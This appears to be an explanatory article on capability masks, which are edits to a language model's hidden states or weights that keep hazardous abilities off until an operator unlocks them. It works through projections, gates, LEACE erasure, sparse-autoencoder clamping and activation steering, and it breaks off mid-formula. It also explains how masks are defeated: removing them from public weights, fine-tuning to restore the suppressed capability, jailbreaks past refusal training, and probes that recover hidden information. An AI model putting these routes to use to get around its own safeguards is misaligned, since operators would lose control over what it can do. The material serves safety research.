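# Masks on a model's hidden states that keep unsafe capabilities switched off until an authorised user unlocks them

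## What it means to mask a capability inside a model

A capability mask is a setting inside an AI model that stops the model from using something it has learned, such as how to write attack code, but lets the operator switch the ability back on. The operator lifts the mask for chosen users, who then get the full model. Everyone else gets a model that does badly on the masked subject and, if the mask works well, about as well as before on the rest. This description fits a family of proposals, most of them from 2025 and 2026, rather than a single established method. The proposals differ in what they switch off and where they keep the permission to switch it back on. Most of the experiments use language models with 5 billion or fewer parameters (also called weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets), far smaller than the leading commercial models.

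### Why one setting for every user fails someone

The motive for masking a capability is dual use. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, point out that the knowledge used to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge used to make biological weapons, and that people who secure computer systems study the same flaws as people who attack them. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but so does someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system, and the wording doesn't show which of them is asking. A safeguard that treats all users alike must therefore either deny the researcher the answer or give it to the attacker. An attacker can also break a plainly harmful request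 into ordinary-looking questions like this one and assemble the answers.

Most deployed models offer every user the same capabilities. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, describe a deployed model as one endpoint with one configuration, so a capability withheld from anonymous users is also withheld from vetted security professionals on the same deployment. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which argues for giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have, lists research on restricting dual-use capabilities to authorised users among the technical work still to do. Verifying users need not inconvenience many people. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. A similar requirement for cybersecurity would probably affect many more people, because cybersecurity overlaps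 with everyday programming.

Developers have other tools, but each has drawbacks. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, and filters are separate classifiers that check what goes in and what comes out. Both leave the capability in place, so a prompt that gets past them (a jailbreak) gives full access to it. A model with refusal training can take context into account, but that context comes from the user, who can make it up. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer shows the capability. Roland and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little further training quickly brought unlearned capabilities back. Unlearning also gives every user the same edited weights. Filtering the training data, for instance by leaving out virology papers, removes a capability more robustly because the model never learns the material, but it leaves nothing to unlock.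 Training a separate model for each group of users solves the problem in principle. Roland and colleagues call this the gold standard but look for a cheaper substitute, since five sets of capabilities would take five training runs and five models to serve.

Filters are the closest alternative to masking, since a company can attach different filter settings to different accounts. Vanagas and colleagues acknowledge that access already varies between users through identity checks, tiers and restricted releases, all of them outside the weights. Justifying a mask therefore takes more than a wish to treat users differently. The mask has to change what the model can compute, so that someone who jailbreaks it gets a weaker model instead of a fully capable one whose filter has failed. Only experiments can show whether a given mask does this.

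### Hidden states and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the list and adds the result to it. The list at any point in the stack is called the token's hidden state. Some layers, called attention layers, also carry information from earlier tokens' hidden states into the current one, so the hidden state at the last word of a question can reflect the whole question. After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

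Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the token's starting list plus everything earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. An edit at one layer can therefore affect all later computation, although a later layer may add back information that the edit deleted.

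A hidden state is a list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. It is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is a unit vector in this space. A state's extent along a direction is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. In two dimensions, the state (3, 4) extends along the direction (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Directions that matter usually mix many entries. Elhage and colleagues explain that there is no reason to expect them to line up with single entries, because rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that acts on it, would not change the model's behaviour.

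Directions are of interest because many concepts seem to line up with them, an idea that researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one formal version. Each concept C₁ to Cₙ that is present in the text has its own vector, c₁ to cₙ, and the hidden state h is their sum:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares directions in a model's hidden states to sliders whose positions change with every input. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark found a direction that separates true statements from false ones across a range of topics. If the ability to design a dangerous virus had its own slider, a mask could hold that slider at zero without changing the others.

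In real models, one behaviour may involve several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states behind different kinds of refusal, such as declining a harmful request and declining a question too incomplete to answer, and found clearly different directions for them. A mask that removes one of these directions may leave much of the behaviour intact. Some concepts also need at least two dimensions to represent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that the days of the week form a circle in the hidden states of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two openly available models. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) returns to this example and examines whether states that appear to fall between two days have moved around the circle or have only shifted with the surrounding text. *The Linear Representation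 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ over when two representations count as the same.

Directions also overlap. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles, and a model may need to represent many more features than that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) works through a toy model of the compromise, known as superposition. Important features get nearly perpendicular directions, while rare ones share the remaining space at odd angles and interfere slightly with each other. A transformer's hidden state is crowded. According to Elhage and colleagues, a single MLP layer (the non-attention kind) typically has four times as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions. An edit along one direction can therefore change several features at once, so a mask aimed at dangerous virology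 may also weaken ordinary biology.

### The design in three parts

Any system of this kind needs a mask that suppresses the capability, a rule for who is exempt, and a mechanism that lifts the mask for them. For example, a provider that masks virology by default might exempt accounts whose holders have shown a biosafety certificate, and the mechanism would be the code that runs the model unmasked for requests from those accounts. The parts can fail independently, and one failure can be enough to expose the capability. An attacker might get past the rule with a stolen password, or use a cleverly worded prompt to draw out the capability while the mask is on.

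*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) divides the work slightly differently. A monitor collects signals about a request, an allocator (the rule) turns those signals into a level of privilege, and an enforcer applies that level while the model runs. The enforcer both masks and unmasks, because at the highest privilege level it removes nothing. It restricts the rank of the model's weight matrices, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a matrix can produce output. Vanagas and colleagues adopt this mechanism and set the rank separately at 84 places in a model of 1.7 billion parameters. They store a profile of these settings for each user or access key.

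Other methods in the family work quite differently. Roland and colleagues add small modules to a model before training, steer what the model learns about each dual-use subject into that subject's module, and leave out a module when the user has no permission for it. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, publish weights that work as an ordinary model; a secret key rearranges about 5% of them to produce a second model with additional abilities. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) scrambles hidden states and gives out keys for roles such as code or mathematics, which is meant to make the model useless to anyone without a correct key.

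Only some of these designs act on hidden states directly. Others lower a rank or omit a module, which changes the hidden states indirectly by changing which weights are used. The designs belong together because each lets an authorised party switch one stored model between levels of ability without retraining it.

### Query access and weight access

An adversary here is anyone who tries to use a masked capability without authorisation. An adversary with query access, such as a customer of a hosted chatbot, can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. An adversary with weight access has the weights and can change them or run them with any code. Anyone who downloads an openly published model has weight access, and so does a thief who copies a private one.

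Whether a mask is secure depends on whether the adversary has only query access or the full weights. When the provider's server applies the mask, someone with query access cannot remove it and has to search for prompts that bring the capability out despite it. Someone with the full weights can remove the mask by deleting a line of code. El Feghali and colleagues argue that rank limiting therefore offers no protection once the weights are public, and they designed their own keyed arrangement for public weights. Vanagas and colleagues confine all their claims to query access and state that their gating does not withstand changes to the weights. Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the dual-use modules before publishing a model. Nobody using the published copy could then switch those modules on, including authorised users.

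Vanagas and colleagues also consider query access by coalitions of users who pool what they receive. Such a group can obtain whatever any of its members can, because no mask prevents an authorised user from passing answers on.

### The terms of the tests

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a comparatively small amount of new text. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its discharge letters to teach it the house style. An adversary with access to the weights can use the same procedure as an attack, fine-tuning a masked model on virology papers to try to restore the capability. Roland and colleagues run this attack on their larger models with 512 passages from each suppressed subject, about half a million tokens, and describe it as a stand-in for an adversary with limited resources. If so little text restores the capability, the model probably had most of it before the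 fine-tuning.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some piece of information in a model's hidden states. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), researchers prompted models to avoid a certain concept. The models complied, but probes still detected the concept with an average score of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experiment used a prompt rather than a mask, and the result is less surprising than it sounds because an instruction to avoid a concept normally mentions it. It still illustrates how probes can distinguish a model that lacks some information from one that only keeps it out of its answers. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but not that the model could use it.

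A mask should lower a model's performance on one set of test material, the forget set, without lowering it on another, the retain set. For the forget set, Vanagas and colleagues use WMDP, a collection of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so the target score is about 25%, which a model with no knowledge would get by guessing. A score well below 25% would be a bad sign, because the model must still identify the correct answers internally to avoid them consistently. The retain set combines subjects close to the forget set (college biology, chemistry and computer science) with more distant ones such as philosophy and international law.

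Collateral loss is the drop in performance that the mask causes on the retain set. If a model answers 60% of college biology questions correctly without the mask and 55% with it, the collateral loss is five percentage points. Subjects close to the masked one are the harder test, since a mask on hazardous biology is more likely to damage college biology than philosophy. Almost any mask would look precise on a retain set made up only of distant subjects. Roland and colleagues caution that where a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

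## How a mask suppresses a direction and how it is learned

The simplest mask deletes one direction from the hidden state. Let h be the state and v a unit vector along the direction to delete. The dot product v·h is the state's extent along v, so v(v·h) is the part of h that lies along v. Subtracting that part gives the masked state:

h' = h − v(v·h)

The masked state h' has zero extent along v, because v·h' = v·h − (v·v)(v·h), and v·v = 1 for a unit vector. For h = (2, 1, 3) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the extent of h along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The mask subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6, 3), whose extent along v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The third entry stays the same because v has a zero there. This operation is a projection, so applying it a second time changes nothing.

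The same operation in matrix form is h' = (I − vvᵀ)h, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every state as it is, and vvᵀ is the matrix that picks out the part along v. To delete several directions at once, one places them side by side as the columns of a matrix V and computes

h' = (I − VVᵀ)h

The columns must be orthonormal, meaning unit vectors at right angles to each other. If they overlapped, the formula would subtract the shared part more than once. Overlapping directions can be replaced with orthonormal ones that span the same space, which always exist and are easy to compute.

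Setting a state's extent along v to zero can have side effects. If states normally extend by about 5 along v whatever the text is about, a state with 0 there is unlike any that occurred in training, and the later layers may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the capability. A gentler mask sets the extent to its average, a, instead: h' = h − v(v·h − a). Every state then has the same value along v, so that value carries no information.

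### Gates and the choice of basis

A projection deletes a direction completely or leaves it alone. A gate allows anything in between. Let U be a square matrix whose orthonormal columns cover the whole space, and let m be a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each column:

h' = U diag(m) Uᵀ h

From right to left, Uᵀ finds the state's component along each column of U, diag(m) multiplies each component by its own gate value, and U converts the result back into a hidden state. If every gate is 1, the output is h, so unlocking the model means setting all the gates to 1. If some gates are 0 and the rest are 1, the formula is the projection above.

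In the example, U could have the columns (0.6, 0.8, 0), (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The state (2, 1, 3) has extents 2, −1 and 3 along these columns. With gates 0, 1 and 1, the result is (0.8, −0.6, 3), as before. If the gate on the column (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 0.25 instead, the result is (1.1, −0.2, 3), which still extends along v by 0.5. A hard gate takes only the values 0 and 1, while a soft gate can also take values in between. Soft gates weaken a signal without removing the information in it, so a later layer or a probe could multiply the 0.5 by four to recover the original 2.

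The columns of U, called the basis, determine which directions a mask can remove separately. With U = I, each gate controls one entry of the hidden state, often called a neuron. Only m has to be learned, but these gates cannot delete a direction that mixes several entries without deleting others too. In the example, deleting v requires zeroing the first two entries, which leaves (0, 0, 3) and also removes the component along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6, 0).

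Training the rotation U along with the gates avoids this. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) trained such a rotation for Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, to find where it holds intermediate results while deciding whether a price falls between two bounds. They copied a state's values along the candidate directions from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed as their hypothesis predicted. They wanted to locate variables rather than suppress them, but their rotation and the mask over its coordinates have the same form as a gate on a capability. Alpaca's states have 4,096 entries, so the full rotation has 16.8 million numbers. A mask that deletes only ten directions needs 40,960, because I − VVᵀ depends only on the ten columns of V.

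The remaining common choice is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each of a model's hidden states as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder computes a strength for every feature and keeps only the few strongest. A decoder multiplies each of these features' vectors by its strength and adds the results. Training minimises the squared difference between the original state and this reconstruction. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders that expand states 16-fold, into 20,480 features. In the versions for single objects and styles, about 32 features are active at a time.

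There are too many features for all of them to be at right angles to one another, so the formula with U no longer applies. The mask changes the strengths z of the chosen features to z' and adds the difference to the state, h' = h + D(z' − z), where D holds the feature vectors. The part of the state that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays unchanged. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes a simple method for choosing the features, which looks for those often active on the forget set, such as text about biological weapons, and rarely active on the retain set.

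Which basis is best remains unsettled, but *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) offers one broad comparison. It is a benchmark for methods that locate a variable inside a language model, with tasks such as two-digit arithmetic and school science questions. Learned rotations did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than raw neurons. One difference is that the rotations were fitted to the variable in question, while an ordinary autoencoder learns its dictionary without being fitted to any particular variable. The ranking also may not carry over to capabilities, because an intermediate result in arithmetic is much simpler than the ability to plan an experiment with a pathogen.

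### Training the gates

To learn a mask, researchers usually freeze the model's weights and train only the gates, and the basis if it is not fixed in advance. The training adjusts them to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the masked model is from what its designers want. With the convention that m = 1 leaves a direction alone, a typical loss is

L = α·L_forget + β·L_retain + γ·average(1 − mᵢ)

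where α, β and γ set the relative importance of the terms. The forget term is low when the masked model does badly on the forget set, and the retain term is low when it still behaves like the original elsewhere. The last term is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the number of gates that are closed. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives a weighted sum of forget and retain terms as a common formulation of unlearning too.

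In an early example, *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) masked individual weights, and in other runs neurons, in the upper half of the layers of GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They aimed to suppress small groups of facts, such as "a cafe is a restaurant". Their forget term pulled the model's predictions for the missing word towards a uniform distribution, in which every word is equally likely. Their two retain terms, one for other facts in the same format and one for ordinary text, compared the masked model's predictions with the original's.

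They then dropped one term at a time in the smallest model. The table gives the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, averaged over three groups of facts. A good mask raises perplexity on the target facts and barely changes it in the other columns.

| Training objective | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | +378.1 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
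| No forget term | −7.2 | −3.2 | +0.2 |
| No retain term for other facts | +21,141.1 | +1,697.5 | +0.2 |
| No retain term for ordinary text | +259.8 | +9.0 | +25.9 |

Without the forget term, the model became slightly better at the facts it was supposed to lose. Without the retain term for other facts, training suppressed the few target facts by damaging every fact in the same format, which was easier than isolating them. The score on ordinary text stayed intact and would not have revealed this damage. Bayazit and colleagues did not run the objective without its sparsity penalty, because the search then stays at the mask size it starts with. The penalty also keeps the mask from covering weights unrelated to the target.

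For a capability such as virology, nobody can assemble a complete set of examples of what the model should keep. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) instead uses an approximate retain set, which combines neighbouring material, such as harmless academic texts, with general text, such as Wikipedia articles. Training a mask this way does not protect useful abilities that neither kind of text covers.

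A yes-or-no mask raises a technical problem. Training works by computing how a tiny change in each number would change the loss, and a hard gate cannot change by a tiny amount. The usual solution is a continuous relaxation. Each gate gets a score l, which can be any real number, and the training computes

s = σ((l + ε) / τ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, ε is random noise, and τ is the temperature. Without noise, a gate with a score of 1 has s = 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and more than 0.9999 at a temperature of 0.1. The noise makes gates with scores near 0 open on some training steps and close on others, so both settings influence the result. Bayazit and colleagues round s to 0 or 1 when they run the model but compute the adjustments as if they had not rounded it. Wu and colleagues keep s unrounded during training while gradually lowering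 the temperature, and round only at the end. They also train the position of the boundary between masked and unmasked coordinates, so they don't need a separate run for every possible number of directions.

Vanagas and colleagues set the rank limits described earlier by searching over settings instead of using gradient-based training, and they score each candidate on the accuracy it leaves. Suppression earns credit only until accuracy falls to the level of guessing, because lower accuracy is a sign that the model still has the knowledge. Bayazit and colleagues' uniform target likewise gives no reward for making the correct word less likely than the others. Vanagas and colleagues' score also subtracts a penalty for each retained subject whose accuracy falls by more than a set tolerance, and another for loss of fluency, which multiple-choice accuracy does not measure.

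A mask can reach a low loss without covering every place where the model holds the information. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points, the weight masks for the same facts had only 3–4% of their weights in common. Applying three such masks together raised perplexity on the target facts by an average of 1,984, compared with 379 for one mask, so a single mask had left a good deal to remove. The increase on other facts also grew, from 0.7 to 44.9. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) criticises methods of this kind more generally for assuming that sensitive information is concentrated in identifiable subspaces or neurons. It also argues that suppressing information in a model's output does not guarantee that the information has left its hidden states.

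The damage also depended on whether the masks applied to weights or neurons. On facts drawn from WordNet, a database of word meanings, masks over weights removed about 1.4% of the weights they could reach and left perplexity on other facts almost unchanged. Masks over neurons suppressed the targeted facts more strongly but raised perplexity on other facts by 22, from a starting value of 73. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that superposition is the cause.

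### Folding a mask into the weights

The masks so far are extra steps that run alongside the model. An operator can also build a projection into the weights. Suppose a layer computes an internal list of numbers a and adds Wa to the hidden state, where W is its output matrix. Deleting v from this contribution gives (I − vvᵀ)Wa, which equals W'a for

W' = (I − vvᵀ)W

The operator computes W' once, stores it in place of W, and runs the model with no extra work. If the layer also adds a constant vector, that vector needs the same treatment.

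Editing one layer is not enough, because the hidden state is a running sum and its extent along v is the total of what every layer has contributed along v. If the next layer adds (0.5, 0.5, 0) to the masked state (0.8, −0.6, 3), the new state extends along v by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and later layers can use that value. The operator must therefore edit every matrix that writes to the hidden state after the point where v is to disappear. Removing v from the whole model requires editing the table of starting vectors for the tokens and the output matrix of every attention and MLP layer. In a model with 32 blocks, each with one attention layer and one MLP layer, that is 65 matrices.

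Folding a hard projection into all the weight matrices gives the same result as projecting the state after every layer. The two methods differ for a soft gate, because a gate of 0.5 in the weights halves each contribution once, while a gate of 0.5 on the running state halves the early contributions again at every layer, until almost nothing is left of them. Masks that depend on the input cannot be folded into fixed matrices. Folding also removes the switch, so an operator who wants to unlock the model for one user has to restore the original matrices or run an unmasked copy alongside the masked one.

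### Erasure by formula

For some purposes, a mask needs no gradual training. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a formula for removing a labelled concept from hidden states while changing the states as little as possible. Suppose each state carries one of two labels, for instance "about viruses" and "about something else". Let μ be the average of all states and δ the difference between the averages of the two groups. With two labels, their formula reduces to

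h' = h − δ(u·(h − μ))

The vector u depends on δ and on how the entries of the hidden state vary together, and it is scaled so that u·δ = 1. This resembles the projection at the start of the section, except that the vector used to measure the state differs from the vector subtracted. Any u with u·δ = 1 makes the averages of the two groups equal. Belrose and colleagues show which u minimises the average squared change to the states, and it usually doesn't give the perpendicular projection. They find it by rescaling the space so that the states vary equally in every direction, projecting there, and undoing the rescaling.

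A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies the entries of a state by fixed weights and adds up the results, so its average score for a group depends only on the group's average state. If the groups have equal averages, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function, including the ones usually used to train probes. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse, that this guarantee holds only if the averages are equal.

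The guarantee covers only linear probes trained in the standard way. Suppose that along some direction the virus texts have the values −1, −1 and 2, and the other texts have 0, 0 and 0. Both groups average 0, so such a probe learns nothing, but a cut-off at −0.5 still sorts five of the six texts correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear score can still be informative when the averages are equal, if it is judged by how well it ranks pairs of examples. A nonlinear probe can separate the groups perfectly by squaring the values, which gives 1, 1 and 4 against 0, 0 and 0.

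A language model is nonlinear, so its later layers could in principle use information that no linear probe can detect. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear adversary without damaging the hidden states, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They note that, in the worst case, the states could hold the concept in encrypted form.

LEACE's clear advantage is that it deletes far fewer dimensions. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the directions the probe relies on. To remove part of speech (18 categories, such as noun and verb) from the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, the older method deleted 360 dimensions, while LEACE deleted 17. Even after the older method's 360 deletions, probes still did better than always guessing the most common category. LEACE's smaller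 edits make it possible to erase a concept at every layer, which reduced the output to gibberish when done with the older method.

As with folded projections, the layers cannot be treated independently, because a change at one layer alters the states at all later ones. Formulas fitted to the unedited model may therefore miss part of the concept. Belrose and colleagues instead fit the layers in order, each on states already edited at the earlier layers. When they erased part of speech this way from LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69, and a comparable method that ignores correlations between entries raised it to 3.24. Much of the rise to 1.73 presumably reflects how heavily the model relies on grammar, but the second method's additional increase is collateral damage.

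Part of speech is a broad property of almost every word, and Belrose and colleagues say that tests on much narrower concepts are still needed. Capabilities are also harder to label, as the formula requires, because the obvious label, whether a text is about viruses, marks a topic rather than a capability. A model might still answer questions about viruses after a linear probe can no longer detect the topic in its hidden states. *Nullify* (2026) uses closed-form calculation for something closer to masking knowledge. Its method runs the model once on each prompt in a forget set and a retain set, then uses the resulting states to calculate a matrix for each chosen layer. The matrix is used to add a correction to the hidden states, while the weights stay frozen.

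### Why related subjects suffer

Suppose hazardous virology has the direction v = (1, 0) and ordinary biology has the direction w = (0.6, 0.8). A question about ordinary biology alone produces the state 5w = (3, 4), whose projection onto w is 5. The mask removes the component along v and leaves (0, 4), whose projection onto w is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The mask therefore weakens the ordinary biology signal by 36% even on a harmless question.

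In general, deleting v reduces the signal along w by the fraction (v·w)², here 0.6² = 0.36. The loss is zero when v and w are perpendicular and 81% when v·w = 0.9. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so deleting one removes on average 1/4,096 of the signal along the other, and deleting ten random directions removes about a quarter of one percent. This fits the negligible effect of random erasure on LLaMA. The damage from a mask thus depends mostly on how closely the deleted directions resemble useful ones, and much less on how many are deleted.

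The mask can protect w by measuring along one vector and subtracting another. With u = (1, −0.75), u·v = 1 and u·w = 0, so the mask h' = h − v(u·h) now leaves the ordinary question (3, 4) unchanged. A question that combines both subjects, 2v + 5w = (5, 4), becomes (3, 4), so the mask removes the hazardous part and keeps all the ordinary part. SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* discusses, applies this idea to labelled data. It keeps the guarantee against linear probes while preserving the relation between the states and the labels of a protected task. However, the designer has to know what to protect, and each additional protected concept restricts u further. If v is itself a combination of protected directions, no suitable u exists.

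### Suppressing features only when they are active

Image generators illustrate both selective masking and the problem of overlap. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until an image appears. Kim and colleagues place a sparse autoencoder at one layer of Stable Diffusion, an openly available diffusion model, and suppress features that correspond to an unwanted object or style. The model's own weights do not change, and the operator can remove the autoencoder.

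The method selects features using a score from SAeUron, an earlier system. A feature's score is its share of all feature activity on images of the target concept minus its share on other images. Features that fire almost everywhere score low and stay out of the mask. While the model runs, the mask changes a selected feature only if its strength exceeds its average over the whole data set. It then multiplies the strength by the feature's average on the target concept and by a negative number. Suppose the overall average is 0.2, the average on the target is 1.5, and the negative number is −0.1. A strength of 2 becomes −0.1 × 1.5 × 2 = −0.3, while a strength of 0.1 stays at 0.1. The threshold leaves the feature unchanged in images where it is barely present. The negative number pushes the state away from the concept instead of only deleting it, which makes the method somewhat closer to activation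 steering.

A mask applied at the right time can still suppress the wrong concept, because an ordinary sparse autoencoder isn't trained to give related concepts separate features. It can often reconstruct states with fewer active features if "dogs in cartoon style" and "flowers in cartoon style" share some. Kim and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls together the features of images with the same concept and pushes apart those of images with different concepts, most strongly when the concepts share either the object or the style. They also added a layer to the encoder. With these changes, different objects no longer shared any selected features.

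The hardest test was to remove one combination of object and style while keeping the object in other styles and the style with other objects. The new system removed the combination in 94% of cases, compared with 63% for SAeUron. It scored 93% on images with the same style but another object, against SAeUron's 17%, and 92% on images with the same object in other styles, against 76%. The mask increased the time to generate an image by about 2%.

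These gains came from labels, as the advantage of learned rotations in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark probably did. Kim and colleagues needed examples grouped by concept, and they had to tune the number of features and the suppression strength separately for each object. They used one feature with a multiplier of −10 for jellyfish and two features with a multiplier of −0.1 for bears. They tested the method only on image generation, where a classifier can check whether a picture shows a cartoon dog. Nobody has an equally simple way to label every hidden state that contributes to designing a virus.

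## How masking differs from activation steering

Activation steering, which the negative multiplier in Kim and colleagues' method resembles, changes a model's behaviour by editing its hidden states while it runs. In the basic version, the operator adds a fixed vector v to the state, multiplied by a strength α:

h' = h + αv

A positive α should increase the behaviour associated with v, and a negative α should reduce it. To find v, researchers usually compare the model's states on examples with and without the behaviour. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings for refusing ("Sorry I can't") or complying ("Sure! Let me") to make 10,000 contrasting pairs. Their refusal vector is the direction along which the resulting states vary most. Steering does not change the weights, and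 setting α to zero restores the original model, so an operator can switch steering on and off for each user as easily as a mask.

### One direction, two operations

Steering adds the same vector, αv, to every hidden state, while projection removes each state's component along v. Suppose v is a unit vector and α is −2. If a state's component along v is 2, both methods change it to 0. If the component is −1, steering changes it to −3, while projection changes it to 0.

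Steering leaves the two states 3 apart along v, as they were before. A probe that could tell them apart still can if its cut-off is lowered by 2, and later layers could make a similar adjustment. Projection gives both states the same value along v, so nothing in that direction distinguishes them. Steering also disturbs inputs that showed none of the behaviour, since it moves the second state from −1 to −3, possibly further than any ordinary text would. Steering would match projection only if its strength were set separately for each state, to α = −v·h.

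According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), adding directions tests whether they are sufficient to produce a behaviour, while removing them gives evidence on whether they are necessary for it. A capability mask relies on necessity, because deleting a direction does little if the model can produce the behaviour without it, even when adding that direction strongly induces the behaviour.

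Subtracting a concept can also promote unintended words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model in which each concept makes a separate contribution to the score of every possible next word. Suppose the concept of publishing raises the score of "editor" by 3 and lowers the score of an unrelated word by 2. Subtracting the whole contribution lowers "editor" by 3 but raises the unrelated word by 2, and if the subtraction is strong enough, such words dominate the output. Subtracting only the positive contributions avoids this.

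*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same one-sided rule to hidden states. For a unit vector v, the rule is h' = h − v·max(0, v·h), which changes a component of 2 along v to 0 and leaves a component of −1 as it is. This removes the concept where it is present without changing other states, but the remaining negative values can still carry information.

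In practice, deletion can be less precise than steering. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared several edits at a single layer. Deleting a direction by projection wiped out the targeted class of text and the other classes alike, and perplexity became very high. Plain steering affected the target precisely but raised perplexity substantially. A third version steered only the components whose values fell within the target concept's usual range, and it did about as well on the target with much lower perplexity. The experiment was preliminary, but it fits the earlier point that deleting a direction also removes part of every direction that overlaps with it.

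### Conditional steering, clamping and learned edits

Conditional steering adds the vector only when a detector fires. Lee and colleagues extract a second vector c, which represents a kind of prompt, such as harmful requests. Their rule is

h' = h + f·α·v

where f is 1 if the state is sufficiently aligned with c, and 0 otherwise. They measure alignment as the cosine similarity between the state and its own projection onto c, and search for the layer and threshold that best separate harmful from harmless training prompts. On 450 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, the method raised refusals by Qwen 1.5 Chat from 45.8% to 90.7% on the harmful ones, and from 0% to 2.2% on the harmless ones. For Hermes 2 Pro the figures were 19.3% to 83.3% and 1.0% to 2.4%. Unconditional steering made all the tested models refuse harmless prompts far more often as well.

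Reversing the comparison gives an allow-list, so the model refuses everything except one subject, such as health questions. This worked better for subjects that differ clearly from the rest. Allowing only hate speech blocked other categories more effectively than allowing only legal opinions did.

The edit adds a refusal and removes nothing the model would use to answer, so none of this is a suppression mask. The detector could instead trigger a projection, which would make a mask that acts only on certain inputs. That mask would still respond to the prompt rather than to the user's permission, so the operator would need a separate check of who is asking.

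Other conditional methods differ mainly in what the detector controls. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) replaces the on-off switch with a strength that varies continuously with the input. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a version of angular steering that rotates the state within a plane when the state aligns with a target direction. The rotation can be undone, so it deletes no information. *GAPS* (2026) is the closest to masking in terminology because it computes a mask with one value per neuron, but it applies this mask to the steering vector. A zero in the GAPS mask means that steering does not change the neuron, whereas a zero in a suppression mask deletes the neuron's value.

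Clamping sets a sparse feature to a chosen value regardless of its current strength, so clamping a knowledge feature to zero is a suppression mask. Clamping it to a negative value discards its original strength too, but it also pushes the state away from the concept, as steering does. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), researchers clamped one biology feature while a model answered a question from WMDP. The probability of the correct answer began to fall only at values between −10 and −15. By about −20, the model gave more than 99% probability to one wrong answer. A model that did not know the fact would guess evenly, so the clamp seems to have redirected the answer rather than made the model ignorant of the fact. This result comes from a single question, and a later layer may rebuild what a clamp removes.

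The main method in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) clamps selected biology features when their strength exceeds a threshold. A variant uses the same trigger but changes a single feature associated with refusal, so only the main method masks the biology features.

The most flexible variant is a learned low-rank edit. Wu, Yu and colleagues test one called LoReFT, which can be written for a column vector h as

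h' = h + V(Ah + b − Vᵀh)

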